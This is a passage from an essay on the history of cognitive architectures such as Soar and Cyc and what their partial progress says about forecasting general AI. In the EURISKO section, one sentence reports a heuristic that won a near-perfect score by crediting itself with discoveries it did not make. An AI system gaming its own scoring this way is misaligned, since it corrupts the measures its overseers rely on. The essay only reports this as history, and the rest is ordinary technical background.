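# The Track Record of Cognitive Architecture Projects That Aimed at General Intelligence

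## What a cognitive architecture is, and what graded competence would look like

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, processes and control rules meant to support many different tasks. Since the early 1980s, several research groups have built such systems in the hope of reaching general competence, which is the ability to do many kinds of task, including new ones, without being rebuilt for each. The best-known projects are Soar, ACT-R, Cyc, NARS and OpenCog. All of them ran for many years, and none produced a machine that could do as wide a range of tasks as a person. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimate that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures, though only a small number explicitly pursue general intelligence.

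The history of these projects is relevant to forecasting how far off general machine intelligence is. Forecasters often start from a list of missing pieces, and how useful that list is depends on how a partly finished mind behaves. It may already do a useful share of what a complete one does, and do more with each addition, or it may do almost nothing until the last few pieces are added.

### The architecture and the knowledge in it

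The opposite of a cognitive architecture is a program for one task. The prominent example in the 1980s was the expert system, which holds a specialist's rules for one job, such as diagnosing a class of infections. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that such programs were brittle because they broke down on any problem their builders had not foreseen. Unlike a person, an expert system has no more general knowledge to fall back on when its special knowledge runs out.

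Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, define the architecture as whatever stays constant in a system over time and across fields of application. This includes the short-term and long-term memories, the format of what they hold, and the processes that use and change their contents. The contents are not part of the architecture, just as the programs a computer runs are not part of the computer's architecture.

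Soar separates its code quite strictly from the rules and facts that the code works on. An agent (a program that takes in a situation and acts on it) for stacking blocks runs on the same code as an agent for steering a robot, and only the rules and facts differ. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) reports that people who write Soar agents never program in the underlying C and C++. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) states that learning cannot alter the modules of ACT-R or Soar, or the connections between them. With few exceptions, the machinery responds only to the form of a piece of knowledge, not its subject, so the same process retrieves facts about kettles and facts about aircraft.

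Designers disagree about how much to build into the architecture and how much to leave to added knowledge. Soar, for instance, has no language module. Its agents handle language, to the extent that they can, using knowledge that people have put in.

### Modules, production rules and knowledge bases

A module is a distinguishable part of an architecture, such as a long-term memory or a learning process. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes the modules of ACT-R. When someone at a cash machine tries to remember a PIN, for example, a declarative module searches long-term memory for the number, a visual module identifies the keypad, a manual module controls the hands and a goal module keeps track of what the person is trying to do. Each module has a buffer, a holding area for one item. The central control process can access the buffers but nothing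 else inside the modules, just as the person is aware of the number that comes to mind but not of the search that found it.

That central process works with production rules, instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". An everyday example is "if the kettle is whistling and you want tea, pour the water". ACT-R fires one rule at a time, in a cycle of about 50 milliseconds. In Soar, many rules fire at once, and most only make suggestions. Laird gives the example of a robot with a rule that marks any object within eight inches as close enough to pick up. Another rule proposes moving forward if the robot wants an object, can see it, has lined up with it and is still too far away. A fixed procedure then chooses among the proposals.

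A knowledge base is a store of facts and rules in a formal language that a program can reason over. Cyc has the largest of the five projects. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, lists entries such as "You have to be awake to eat" and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. The program can combine the first entry with the fact that Fred is eating to conclude that Fred is awake. By 1995 Lenat's team had written about a million such statements by hand.

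Laird gives a small example in which most of Soar's modules work together. Someone tells you to imagine the word WOW, turn it upside down, and then say when you last saw that person's sister. Perception turns the speech into symbols. Rules parse the sentence, and semantic memory (the store of facts) supplies the meaning of each word. A spatial-visual system holds the image, rotates it and recognises MOM. Semantic memory then identifies your mother's sister, and episodic memory (the record of past experiences) retrieves your last meeting with her. The example makes it easy to see what would happen if a part were missing.

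### Five views of what was missing

Soar, in use since 1983, is an attempt by Allen Newell, John Laird and their colleagues to run every task through one set of mechanisms. They thought the research around them lacked unity. Newell had complained in the 1970s that "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win", meaning that many separate small studies would never add up to a theory of mind. The introduction to Soar's manual still gives the goal as a system for the full range of tasks, from routine ones to extremely difficult, open-ended problems.

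ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and his group at Carnegie Mellon, is primarily a model of human thought. Anderson and colleagues saw psychology dividing the mind into ever more specialised components, and thought it was neglecting the question "how is it all put back together?"

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is an effort to write down common sense. Lenat believed that programs knew too little to learn or understand language well, and that about a million hand-written statements would be a "critical mass" from which further learning could start. He continued to see too little knowledge as the problem for the rest of the project. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) attributes the errors of language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, to too little understanding of how the everyday world works.

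NARS, Pei Wang's reasoning system, uses one logic that is supposed to handle learning, planning, perception and memory together. Wang objected in *Artificial Intelligence* that mainstream AI research solved problems one domain at a time. He thought it lacked a general ability to adapt. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) defines intelligence as adapting to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources.

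OpenCog, whose leading figure is Ben Goertzel, runs many different processes over one shared memory called the Atomspace, which *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes as a large network. Goertzel thought the missing ingredient was cognitive synergy, in which processes help each other when one would get stuck alone. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), on the system's latest redesign, traces the idea to the way different kinds of memory and learning interact in the human brain.

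These projects test different things. Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog are fairly clear examples of adding modules. Cyc is mainly an example of adding knowledge, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos remark that it makes no claim to general intelligence, though another survey lists it among the architectures that do. Wang rejects separate modules but also builds in stages. Each new layer of his logic adds a richer language and more rules of inference, with the stated aim of making the system more intelligent. Every project expanded something, so it makes sense to ask what else grew along with it.

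### Two patterns and some arithmetic

Graded competence means that an incomplete system already has some general competence, which rises as its builders complete it. In the threshold pattern, an incomplete system has little general competence until nearly all its parts are in place. A toy calculation shows how much the two patterns can differ and how easy it is to mistake their causes.

Suppose a mind has ten parts, and give each a quality between 0 (absent) and 1 (perfect). On one simple assumption competence is the average of the ten. Eight perfect parts and two absent ones then give 0.8. On another assumption competence is the product of the ten, because every task passes through every part and each weak part spoils some of what the others do. A strict zero would then wipe out everything, so let a missing part count as 0.3, on the idea that the system gets by with some crude substitute.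 Eight perfect parts now give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. (With the same allowance for substitutes the average would be 0.86, so the allowance does not explain the gap.)

| Perfect parts out of ten | Average (missing part = 0) | Product (missing part = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.027 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the product column, each added part multiplies competence by the same factor, 3.3. Competence therefore stays near zero for years and then leaps when the last part is added. This tenth part has no special power, and its effect looks dramatic only because it has the most competence to multiply. Under the product rule, progress at every step would show up on a sufficiently sensitive test but not on an ordinary one. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) uses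 a version of synergy to explain why intermediate progress is difficult to measure.

Performance can also rise steeply late in a project without a final part being added. Suppose all ten parts are present from the beginning and overall performance is the product of their qualities. If each part has quality 0.8, the product is about 0.11. At 0.9 it is about 0.35, and at 0.95 about 0.60. Between the first figure and the second, performance more than triples although each part gets only somewhat better. A forecaster who attributed the rise to a breakthrough would be wrong.

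Both rules assume that every task draws on the parts in the same way, which is surely false. In Laird's example, an agent without episodic memory could still imagine the word, rotate it and identify the aunt, but it could not give the last answer. An agent without semantic memory could not interpret the first instruction unless its builder had written the meanings of words into the rules. Suppose instead that each task needs a particular set of the ten parts and fails if any of them is missing. If each task needs two parts, and all pairs are equally common, a system with eight of the ten can do 28 of the 45 possible kinds of task, or 62 percent. It can do 22 percent if each task needs five parts, and none if each needs all ten. The pattern a project shows may therefore depend on how many parts an ordinary task uses.

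The architects' own statements differ on this point. Newell thought that any bit of behaviour has "causal tendrils that extend back through large parts of the total cognitive system", which suggests that each behaviour needs a large set of components and that competence would rise late. Langley and colleagues held that an architecture strictly needs only a few abilities, such as recognition and decision making, to work at all, while the full range of human-level activity seems to need the entire set. That sounds more like graded competence. Only the behaviour of actual partial systems could settle the question.

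### What can mislead in the record

Hand-coded facts and rules can be mistaken for general competence. If a team spends years writing rules about air combat, the resulting agent may fly a simulated fighter well, but much of its skill comes from the team. Langley and colleagues therefore want any comparison of architectures to control for the amount of knowledge in each, and they propose measuring how much performance improves per hour of programmers' time. Counting statements is a poor way to measure knowledge. Lenat rightly called the number of statements in Cyc a red herring, because the single statement that professions are mostly separate from one another saves writing a million statements like "Doctors are rarely plumbers".

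Success at one task is also weak evidence of breadth. In 2022 Laird rated Soar on fifteen capabilities that he considers important for human-like agents, many of them from a list of Newell's. He gave it eight marks of "yes", five of "partial" and two of "no", which averages 0.7 if a "partial" counts as half. Yet after forty years of work with Soar, he felt that there were "essential elements that are still missing". One of his explanations is that a "yes" means only that some agents have shown the capability on some tasks, and researchers tend to take a few such cases as proof that it holds everywhere. He says stricter marking would change many of the items to "partial". His other explanation is that Soar cannot become capable across many tasks on its own, starting from its built-in machinery and some innate knowledge. Even Rosie, a Soar agent that learns new tasks from a human instructor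 in restricted English, does not get very far without close guidance.

A stalled project may also have the wrong design, rather than just being unfinished. Soar's agents lack a large body of common sense, and Laird leaves open whether this is because nobody has entered the knowledge or because Soar's memories and learning processes could not represent and acquire it. More work would fix the first problem, but the second would require a different design. The list of parts may be wrong too. Laird's list includes emotion. The sixteen requirements that Lenat and Marcus set for a trustworthy general AI omit it, but include explicit ethics and the ability to explain every answer. The calculation above assumes that the builders agreed on ten parts, which they never did. The possibility of a wrong design matters especially for the threshold pattern, because a design that will work only when complete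 and one that will never work would both produce poor results along the way.

### Questions for each project

An assessment of any of these projects should first establish what the system could do while parts of it were missing or crude. Langley and colleagues suggest several measures that are better than the best single demonstration: the range of environments in which an architecture supports intelligent behaviour, the effort a developer needs to make it work in each new one, and the variety of tasks a finished agent will carry out on command.

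Another question is whether competence rose when the builders added a module or more knowledge. The most direct evidence would come from ablations, experiments that remove or switch off one part and measure the loss in competence, but these are scarce. Langley and colleagues say that claims about synergy between modules are hard to test, and that even qualitative arguments for it are rare.

Each system needs comparing with the narrow systems of its day, which were built for one task or a small family of tasks. If an expert system with the same rules did the same task equally well, the performance came from the rules rather than the architecture. The case for an architecture starts when its builders can add later tasks with noticeably less effort than the first one took.

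## Soar: one problem-solving mechanism for every task, 1983–1999

In the early 1970s the organisers of a symposium on visual information processing asked Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, to comment on the papers. Newell (1973), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, admired nearly all of them. He wrote that half of him was content with where psychology was going, and the other half was "half distressed and half confused". He did not see how the results would ever add up. Psychologists would discover a phenomenon, run follow-up experiments, and explain it by asking which of two opposites held, for instance whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once.

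One of the remedies Newell proposed was "one program for many tasks", a single system that would have to do everything. A model of one experiment can always be adjusted to fit it, but a program that must also play chess and read a sentence is much harder to fit by tinkering, because an adjustment that helps with one task may spoil another. Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) traces Soar to this remedy, which occupied Newell until he died in 1992. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, he argued that psychology could now attempt theories that posit "a single system of mechanisms that operate together", and he put Soar forward as a candidate.

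*A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) describes the project's rule for giving Soar new abilities. The developers first tried to produce each one with the mechanisms Soar already had, and considered a new mechanism only if that was impossible. They wanted few mechanisms and expected all or nearly all of them to take part in every intelligent act. By the previous section's arithmetic, a mind built this way should show little ability until its last part is in place. But if the parts are few, the builders can get them all running early and then have mostly knowledge left to add. Soar had roughly reached that stage by the mid-1980s.

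### How Soar makes a decision

Soar treats every task as a search. A person describes the task as a problem space of states (the situations that can arise) and operators (the actions that turn one state into another). A standard example is the eight puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. The states are the arrangements of the tiles, the operators slide a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is a particular arrangement.

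Soar's working memory holds the current goal, problem space and state, the chosen operator, and the details of each. In the 1980s, Soar stored every kind of long-term knowledge as production rules.

*SOAR* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) describes a decision as having two phases. In the elaboration phase, all rules whose conditions match working memory fire at the same time. Rules can add things to working memory but cannot delete or change what is there. Because these additions may satisfy the conditions of other rules, the process repeats, usually for fewer than ten rounds, until no rule has anything to add.

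Some of the additions are preferences, which are short statements about a choice, such as that an operator is acceptable, that it should be rejected, that it is better than another, or that the two are equally good. In the decision phase, a fixed procedure that contains no task knowledge reads the preferences. It considers only options that some rule has marked acceptable and no rule has rejected, discards any that are worse than another option, and takes what is left. If several remain and the preferences rate them equally good, it picks one at random.

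In most rule-based systems of the time, firing a rule meant taking an action, so the system had to choose which matching rules to fire. Rosenbloom and colleagues instead regard firing a Soar rule as retrieving a memory. All the matching rules can fire together because none of them commits Soar to an action. A programmer can therefore add a rule without working out how it fits with all the others, and the decision procedure will take it into account.

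### Getting stuck on the eight puzzle

Sometimes the preferences do not lead to a decision. Newell and colleagues distinguish four such impasses. In a tie, several options remain and nothing ranks them. In a conflict, the preferences contradict each other. In a rejection, every option has been ruled out. In a no-change impasse, the procedure finds nothing to alter, typically because Soar has selected an operator and has no rule for carrying it out. In each case, Soar creates a subgoal of resolving the impasse and works on it as it would on any other task, with a problem space, states and operators. If it reaches another impasse there, it creates a further subgoal. Soar in 1987 had no other source of goals, and Newell and colleagues considered this the most novel feature of the design.

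Their worked example starts from the position on the left and aims for the one on the right.

```
start        target
2 8 3        1 2 3
1 6 4        8 _ 4
7 _ 5        7 6 5
```

Seven rules define the puzzle, and fifty-two general rules specify what Soar does by default when it gets stuck. The possible moves are to slide the 6 down, the 7 right or the 5 left. The rules mark all three as acceptable, and no rule ranks them, so Soar reaches a tie. It creates a subgoal to choose between them, and the default rules propose evaluating each in turn.

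Suppose Soar considers the 6 first. It has no rule that gives the value of this move, so it reaches another impasse and creates a second subgoal below the first. By default, it then looks ahead by making the move on an internal copy of the board. It evaluates the result with a simple scoring rule supplied by the programmer: 1 if the move brings a tile to its target cell, −1 if it takes a tile out of its target cell, and 0 otherwise. The 6 belongs in the middle of the bottom row, so its move scores 1. The 7 and the 5 are already in their target cells, so moving either scores −1. Soar turns these scores into preferences, which resolve the tie and end both subgoals, and it moves the 6 down on the real board. In the next position, two moves score 0 and the others −1. Soar rates the best two as equally good, so it chooses between them at random.

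This behaviour is hill climbing, the method of always taking the step that improves the position most. It came from the scoring rule and the way Soar handles ties, without anyone writing a hill-climbing procedure. If Soar can recognise only the finished position, it produces depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it goes before trying another. If it is told that an opponent makes every other move, it produces minimax, the standard method for two-player games. Newell and colleagues reproduced a long list of general-purpose methods like this, most of them by adding one or two independent rules. They report that Soar behaves sensibly, though differently, with any combination of the rules for looking ahead to a limited depth. This is a fairly pure form of graded competence, since each rule was useful without the others. The methods are weak, though, in the sense that they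 help a little with almost any problem and solve few hard ones.

### Chunking: turning the answer into a rule

Soar's only way of learning was chunking. When a subgoal produces a result, Soar writes a new rule, called a chunk, so that it can avoid getting stuck in the same way again. It traces the result back through the rules that led to it and finds the facts they used that were in working memory before the subgoal began. Those facts become the chunk's conditions, and the result becomes its action. Soar then replaces references to particular objects in the chunk with variables.

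The chunk for the move of the 6 amounts to a rule that gives a slide into the gap a score of 1 if the target arrangement has the sliding tile in that cell. The rule doesn't mention the number 6, because Soar only needed to match the tile on the board with the tile in the target and never checked its number. The chunk therefore applies to any tile and any cell, although Soar learned it from one move.

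In one eight-puzzle problem, Soar examined 20 states with learning off and 15 with learning on, because chunks from the early moves helped with the later ones. When it ran the same problem again, it examined 10. Newell and colleagues also let Soar practise on a puzzle with different starting and final positions before giving it the original one. It then needed 16 states rather than 20, so some of what it had learned carried over. The chunks preserved the mistakes of the scoring rule too, which is an imperfect guide to the solution.

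How widely a chunk applies depends on how people describe the task. In another experiment, Soar learned 35 sequences of moves that together solve the eight puzzle from any starting position. Written out separately, the sequences would have taken 170 rules, but Soar needed only 112 because it could use some rules in several sequences. When the researchers changed the description of the board to record explicitly which cells are adjacent and where each tile should go, the number fell to 61, and what Soar learned about one corner also worked for rotated or mirrored versions. This large gain in generality came from a description that people devised. Newell and colleagues listed the ability to create such descriptions among the things Soar still lacked.

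### R1-Soar: the same knowledge in a general architecture

The eight puzzle needs hardly any knowledge. To test Soar on a task that needs a lot, the group rebuilt part of R1, a commercial expert system at Digital Equipment Corporation. R1 took an order for a VAX or PDP-11 computer and worked out how to put the components together. By about 1984 it had 3,300 rules and descriptions of over 7,000 components. *R1-Soar* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1985), co-written by R1's creator, John McDermott, presented the Soar version as an experiment in combining expert knowledge with general problem solving. The initial version covered about 16 percent of what R1 did and a later one about 25 percent, including the most complex part, fitting modules into the machine within limits on power and cabling.

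The base version contained the physical manipulations involved in configuring a computer and the constraints on the result, but no guidance about which step to prefer. Two further versions added this guidance as hand-written rules. Newell and colleagues report how many decision steps each version took on one small order.

| Version | Advice rules added by hand | Steps, learning off | Steps, learning on | Chunks learned | Steps when run again |
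|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 59 | 7 |
| Partial | 2 | 243 | 111 | 14 | 7 |
| Full | 10 | 150 | 90 | 12 | 7 |

The base version had no expertise but could still configure the computer, in about 29 minutes. Adding two rules of advice cut the number of steps by 86 percent, to 243. Eight more rules cut it only to 150, which took two and a half minutes. The earliest additions mattered most, whereas in the threshold pattern the last ones do.

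That holds only for advice about which operators to use. The base version already had every operator the order required, and if the rules for one had been missing, no amount of search could have completed the order. The table therefore shows a system learning which of its existing operators to use. The version that covered 25 percent of the task had nine problem spaces containing 34 operators, written by people. Newell and colleagues thought extending it to full coverage would be straightforward but not worth the effort.

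The columns with learning off and on come close to an ablation of chunking. Without it, Soar lost only speed. The 7 steps in the final column come from running the same order a second time, when Soar had already stored most of the answer. A better test of learning is whether practice on some orders helps with others. The larger version of R1-Soar worked through 15 typical orders, keeping its chunks from each. On this pass it needed 14 percent fewer steps than without learning, mainly because of savings within each order. The effect of one order on another was small and sometimes harmful, because a chunk that was too general sent Soar down a wrong path and it took time to recover. After two learning passes over the same 15 orders, the saving on a rerun had risen to 84 percent. Newell and colleagues blamed some of the weak transfer between orders on the hand-written rules. Many of these tested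 for particular numbers when comparing two values would have been enough, which made the chunks needlessly specific too.

They also compared R1-Soar with R1, which used the same knowledge. The larger version of R1-Soar was about one and a half times slower than R1, after they allowed for differences in the underlying software, so the general architecture did not do the job better than the narrow system. But R1 relied as far as possible on recognising what to do, while R1-Soar could start searching whenever recognition failed. This answers Lenat's complaint that expert systems are brittle, as long as the problem stays inside the spaces that people have described.

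### When learned rules cost more than they save

All these figures count steps. With learning switched on, steps did not all take the same time, so the figures don't reliably measure speed. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, showed that chunking could reduce the number of steps and still make Soar much slower overall.

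The cause is how a computer checks whether a rule applies. Each condition of a rule is a query to working memory, and the conditions have to agree with each other, so the program may have to try many combinations. In the eight puzzle, working memory records the board as nine pairings of a tile with a cell. A rule that refers to two different pairings has 9 × 8 = 72 possible matches before other conditions rule any out, and one that refers to four has 3,024. Chunks often have this problem because they condense a long stretch of problem solving into a single rule and tend to inherit many conditions. Soar must also check its rules continually, including chunks that turn out not to apply. It already reordered the conditions of each chunk to reduce the number of combinations, but this did not guarantee that the number would be small.

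To solve this, Tambe and colleagues proposed limiting what rules can express. If each attribute of an object may have only one value, each condition can match in only one way, and the work of checking a rule grows in proportion to its length rather than exponentially. But the programmer must then find another way to represent a set, such as the nine pairings on the board, and what Soar learns may be less general.

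Expensive chunks are a problem for the idea that a system improves by accumulating knowledge. Soar was supposed to learn all the time, on every task, and keep everything it learned. But a learned rule can take more computation than it saves, so a system that knows more may perform worse. Chunking remains one of Soar's core capabilities, but it is off by default, according to *Procedural Knowledge Learning* in the current Soar manual.

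### What Newell and Laird claimed, and what they said was missing

Newell and colleagues said that Soar realised the capabilities of a general intelligence "only in part". They listed 24 tasks that they had run on it by 1987: 13 standard toy problems, five small routine tasks, three expert-system tasks including R1-Soar, and three small demonstrations such as parsing sentences. They admitted that the sample was unsystematic and that it was "not entirely surprising" that Soar could do these tasks, since anyone could add the knowledge each one required.

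Soar's designers made broader claims about the system's structure in eleven hypotheses, including that production rules suit all long-term knowledge, that every goal arises from an impasse, and that chunking is *the* general learning mechanism. They wrote that they had no indication yet of where the limits of chunking lay. In 1991, Rosenbloom and colleagues were still optimistic and expected the system to come gradually closer to general intelligence as results accumulated.

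In 1987 Soar still lacked many capabilities, including deliberate planning, learning from instruction or reading, recovery from chunks that are too general, interaction with an outside environment, and acquiring facts from that environment. It also could not acquire new tasks automatically, which was the most serious gap for general competence because a person still had to write the problem space for every new task by hand. The 24 tasks show that one engine could run many different programs, but they are much weaker evidence that it was getting closer to working without a programmer.

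Newell and colleagues recognised that each missing ability might force a change in the architecture, but expected that most would not require a major extension. That expectation was too optimistic. The version Laird described in 2022 has separate memories for facts and past events, as well as reinforcement learning, none of which were in the 1987 design.

### TacAir-Soar: a simulated air force

*Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar*, another account by the Soar group, lists real-time interaction with the outside world among the abilities a general intelligence needs. Soar gained that ability, and the most ambitious use of it was TacAir-Soar, a simulated military pilot under development from 1992. It was meant for large training exercises, which needed far more aircraft than there were people available to fly them. The program did not need vision, because the simulator supplied readings such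 as altitude as numbers.

The major test came in 1997, in a training exercise named Synthetic Theater of War. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird et al., 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise for 48 hours without a break. The system could carry out most types of airborne mission that American forces fly in fixed-wing aircraft, coordinate with people and other simulated aircraft, and accept new orders in flight.

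*Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, describes a week of training in July 1998 in which TacAir-Soar also flew alongside people, completing more than 200 sorties with human F-16 pilots in simulators. One pilot lost his flight leader, joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance until a controller corrected him. For the first two days the program shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did, but its planes were too busy chasing them to carry out their main missions, which were attacks on air defences and airfields.

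This is the most useful result Soar produced in the period, on a task far more practical than the eight puzzle. It is harder to say how much of it is due to the architecture. Jones and colleagues call the innovation "primarily a matter of scale and integration". The tactics came from people. According to Nielsen and colleagues, the developers linked the rules to the documents, military doctrine and expert interviews that justified them, so that an outsider could check where each behaviour came from. Jones and colleagues do not include learning among the abilities they say TacAir-Soar combined, and the exercise gives no reason to credit chunking with any of its success.

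The architecture probably contributed to the way the rules worked together. A simulated pilot must drop its current task when a missile appears and return to the mission afterwards. Soar is well suited to this because it reconsiders its goals at every decision and abandons a subgoal as soon as it no longer matters. Measuring that contribution would require running the same tactical rules on a simpler rule interpreter and comparing the results. A similar comparison exists for R1, where the knowledge accounted for most of the performance.

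The program could also handle only what its rules covered. In a 1998 demonstration, a human pilot led a TacAir-Soar wingman by voice, and a newcomer needed only about five minutes to learn the vocabulary. The system could not interpret arbitrary orders, but this mattered less than it would elsewhere because military pilots speak in standard brief phrases. The first pilot to try it was careless with those phrases, and his wingman drifted out of sight. When he told it to turn to heading 270, it stayed on course and asked him to authenticate the order, as its rules required.

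## Cyc: writing down common sense until the system could learn by itself, 1984–2026

People wrote nearly all the knowledge in R1 and TacAir-Soar, and neither program was much use outside what that knowledge covered. Douglas Lenat planned to overcome this kind of limit by writing down far more, starting with what everybody knows, until a program had enough common sense to learn the rest by reading. The idea came from his work on two earlier programs, which both made discoveries for a while and then stopped.

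### Why AM and EURISKO ran out of discoveries

AM, the Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project of 1976. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long essay that draws on archival research into Lenat's work, describes how it operated. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to try. One heuristic was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly more general version may be more interesting. AM scored each task on its list and always took the one with the highest score. Heuristics that fitted the task could then add new concepts or tasks. In this way AM reached the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat supplied names such as "prime numbers" when he recognised what AM had found.

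AM then ran out of discoveries and drifted into trivial arithmetic. Lenat estimated that about 24 heuristics contributed to a typical discovery and that a typical heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. If so, a program makes roughly as many discoveries as it has heuristics, and one that starts with a few hundred heuristics and cannot add any will stop after a few hundred discoveries. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown wrote that AM was ultimately limited by its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up.

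Lenat first expected that AM could study heuristics as one more field, but this proved much harder than he thought. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short Lisp program. A small change to such a program often produces another meaningful piece of mathematics, but a small change to the Lisp code of a heuristic nearly always produces rubbish. Lenat therefore designed a language for his next program, EURISKO, that splits a heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, so that changing one part usually leaves a rule that makes sense.

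EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the July 1981 championship, in which players designed a fleet within a budget of a trillion imaginary credits, weighing some fifty factors for each ship. Most entrants built about 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, of which 75 were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. It won, and EURISKO won again the next year with a different fleet after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and the program 40 percent. Each morning he reviewed the night's results, deleted bad heuristics and added some of his own. The program needed this supervision. One heuristic, for example, had earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising conjecture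 appeared.

EURISKO eventually stopped making progress too, because its rules for finding heuristics were also limited in number. Lenat decided that people don't get stuck in the same way because they can draw on a vast store of general knowledge and borrow ideas from distant fields, as when a doctor thinks of an infection as an invading army.

This was a plausible diagnosis, but Lenat had not tested it. Haase observed in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed AM. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies that might have explained its successes and failures. Lenat's findings about Lisp point to another explanation. If AM did well because its language happened to suit mathematics, a program that gets stuck may need a better way to represent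 its subject, and facts about everyday life might not help. Lenat committed himself to decades of writing down common sense before any experiment had compared the two explanations.

### The knowledge pump

Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He thought that learning from text depends on already knowing a great deal. He later illustrated this with two sentences: the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence, and the police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence. Only someone who knows a little about police and demonstrators can tell who "they" are in each. A program therefore needs a lot of knowledge before it can read, but reading is the quickest way to acquire it. Lenat planned to have people write the initial stock by hand, which he compared to priming a pump. After that, the program would learn without their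 help.

Lenat and two colleagues argued in a plan published in 1985 that each addition to the knowledge base should make the next one easier. People usually add an entry by copying a similar one and editing it, and the more entries there are, the closer the best match will be. The program could then do some of the editing by analogy. For example, it might have a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, and a table that matches warfare to medicine, with soldiers corresponding to bacteria and weapons to drugs. It could propose a medical version of the rule with most of the substitutions made, and a person would only have to judge the result.

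The team intended to encode about 400 encyclopedia articles, one of each kind, and then to hire a larger staff to enter all 30,000 articles of a one-volume encyclopedia. At one paragraph per person per day, this came to about 150 person-years over roughly a decade. But the most useful knowledge was what the articles left unstated. One example in the plan is "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death because they know that a person must be alive to learn anything, that news of famous people travels, and that bitter enemies take an interest in each other. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, nobody would expect Wellington to have heard. By 1990 the team had shifted its focus from the contents of encyclopedias to the knowledge readers need to understand them.

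The plan forecast that the first few thousand pieces of common sense would be the most useful, with smaller gains after that, but that learning by reading would begin only at a critical mass. In 1985 a typical article required dozens of new concepts, and the plan guessed that the rate would eventually settle at about one new concept for every ten articles. It also proposed a sensible test of partial competence, which was to connect Cyc to existing expert systems and see whether they performed better. But if they did not, one explanation the plan allowed was that Cyc had not yet passed the "knee of the curve", so a poor result halfway through could not distinguish a project on course from one that would never work.

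### CycL, contexts and statements that are usually true

Cyc first stored its knowledge in frames, which are forms with labelled slots. The frame for coke, the fuel, had slots for its colour, its ingredients and the process that produces it. Frames are awkward for expressing a relation among three things, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and even more awkward for expressing what Israel believes the United States wants. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a language of formal logic that can express nearly anything people say to each other.

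CycL forces its users to spell out what English leaves to the reader. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share the king and not the mother. In logic, the king sentence becomes "there is a king x such that, for each Swede y, x is y's king", while the mother sentence puts "for each Swede" at the front. Events need similar care. A three-place relation for "John gave Mary a book" leaves nowhere to add that it happened in August or in a library. Cyc instead treats the event as an object and attaches separate statements to it, roughly like this:

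```
(isa Event123 Event)
(sender Event123 John)
(receiver Event123 Mary)
(givenObject Event123 Book134)
```

Anyone can add a line for the date or the place without changing the others.

Almost all of these statements are true only by default. Teachers spend much of the day sitting, but gym teachers don't, though a gym teacher recovering from an injury may. Early versions of Cyc gave each statement a numerical certainty, but dozens of people were inventing these numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and the numbers became unmanageable. Cyc now collects arguments for and against an answer and applies rules about which to prefer. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Fred's town speak Basque. Cyc will conclude that Fred speaks Basque, because the statement about the town is more specific.

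Cyc also divides its knowledge into microtheories, which are contexts that each hold statements with shared assumptions. Jedi can exist in the Star Wars context and not in the real-world one without contradiction. A statement can move to another context only together with its assumptions. The statement that people can usually see each other's noses assumes there is light, so it does not carry over into a context of total darkness. Contexts also keep statements short, because nobody has to write "in 2023" in front of every statement in the 2023 context. Lenat and Marcus counted about 10,000 named contexts in 2023. Liu quotes a study of ResearchCyc, a version for academic users, in which a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right context for a statement.

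### One inference, step by step

Lenat and Marcus work through an example. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Cyc can answer with six everyday rules:

1. People love their children.
2. A daughter is one of her parents' children.
3. Whoever sees an event knows who did what.
4. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
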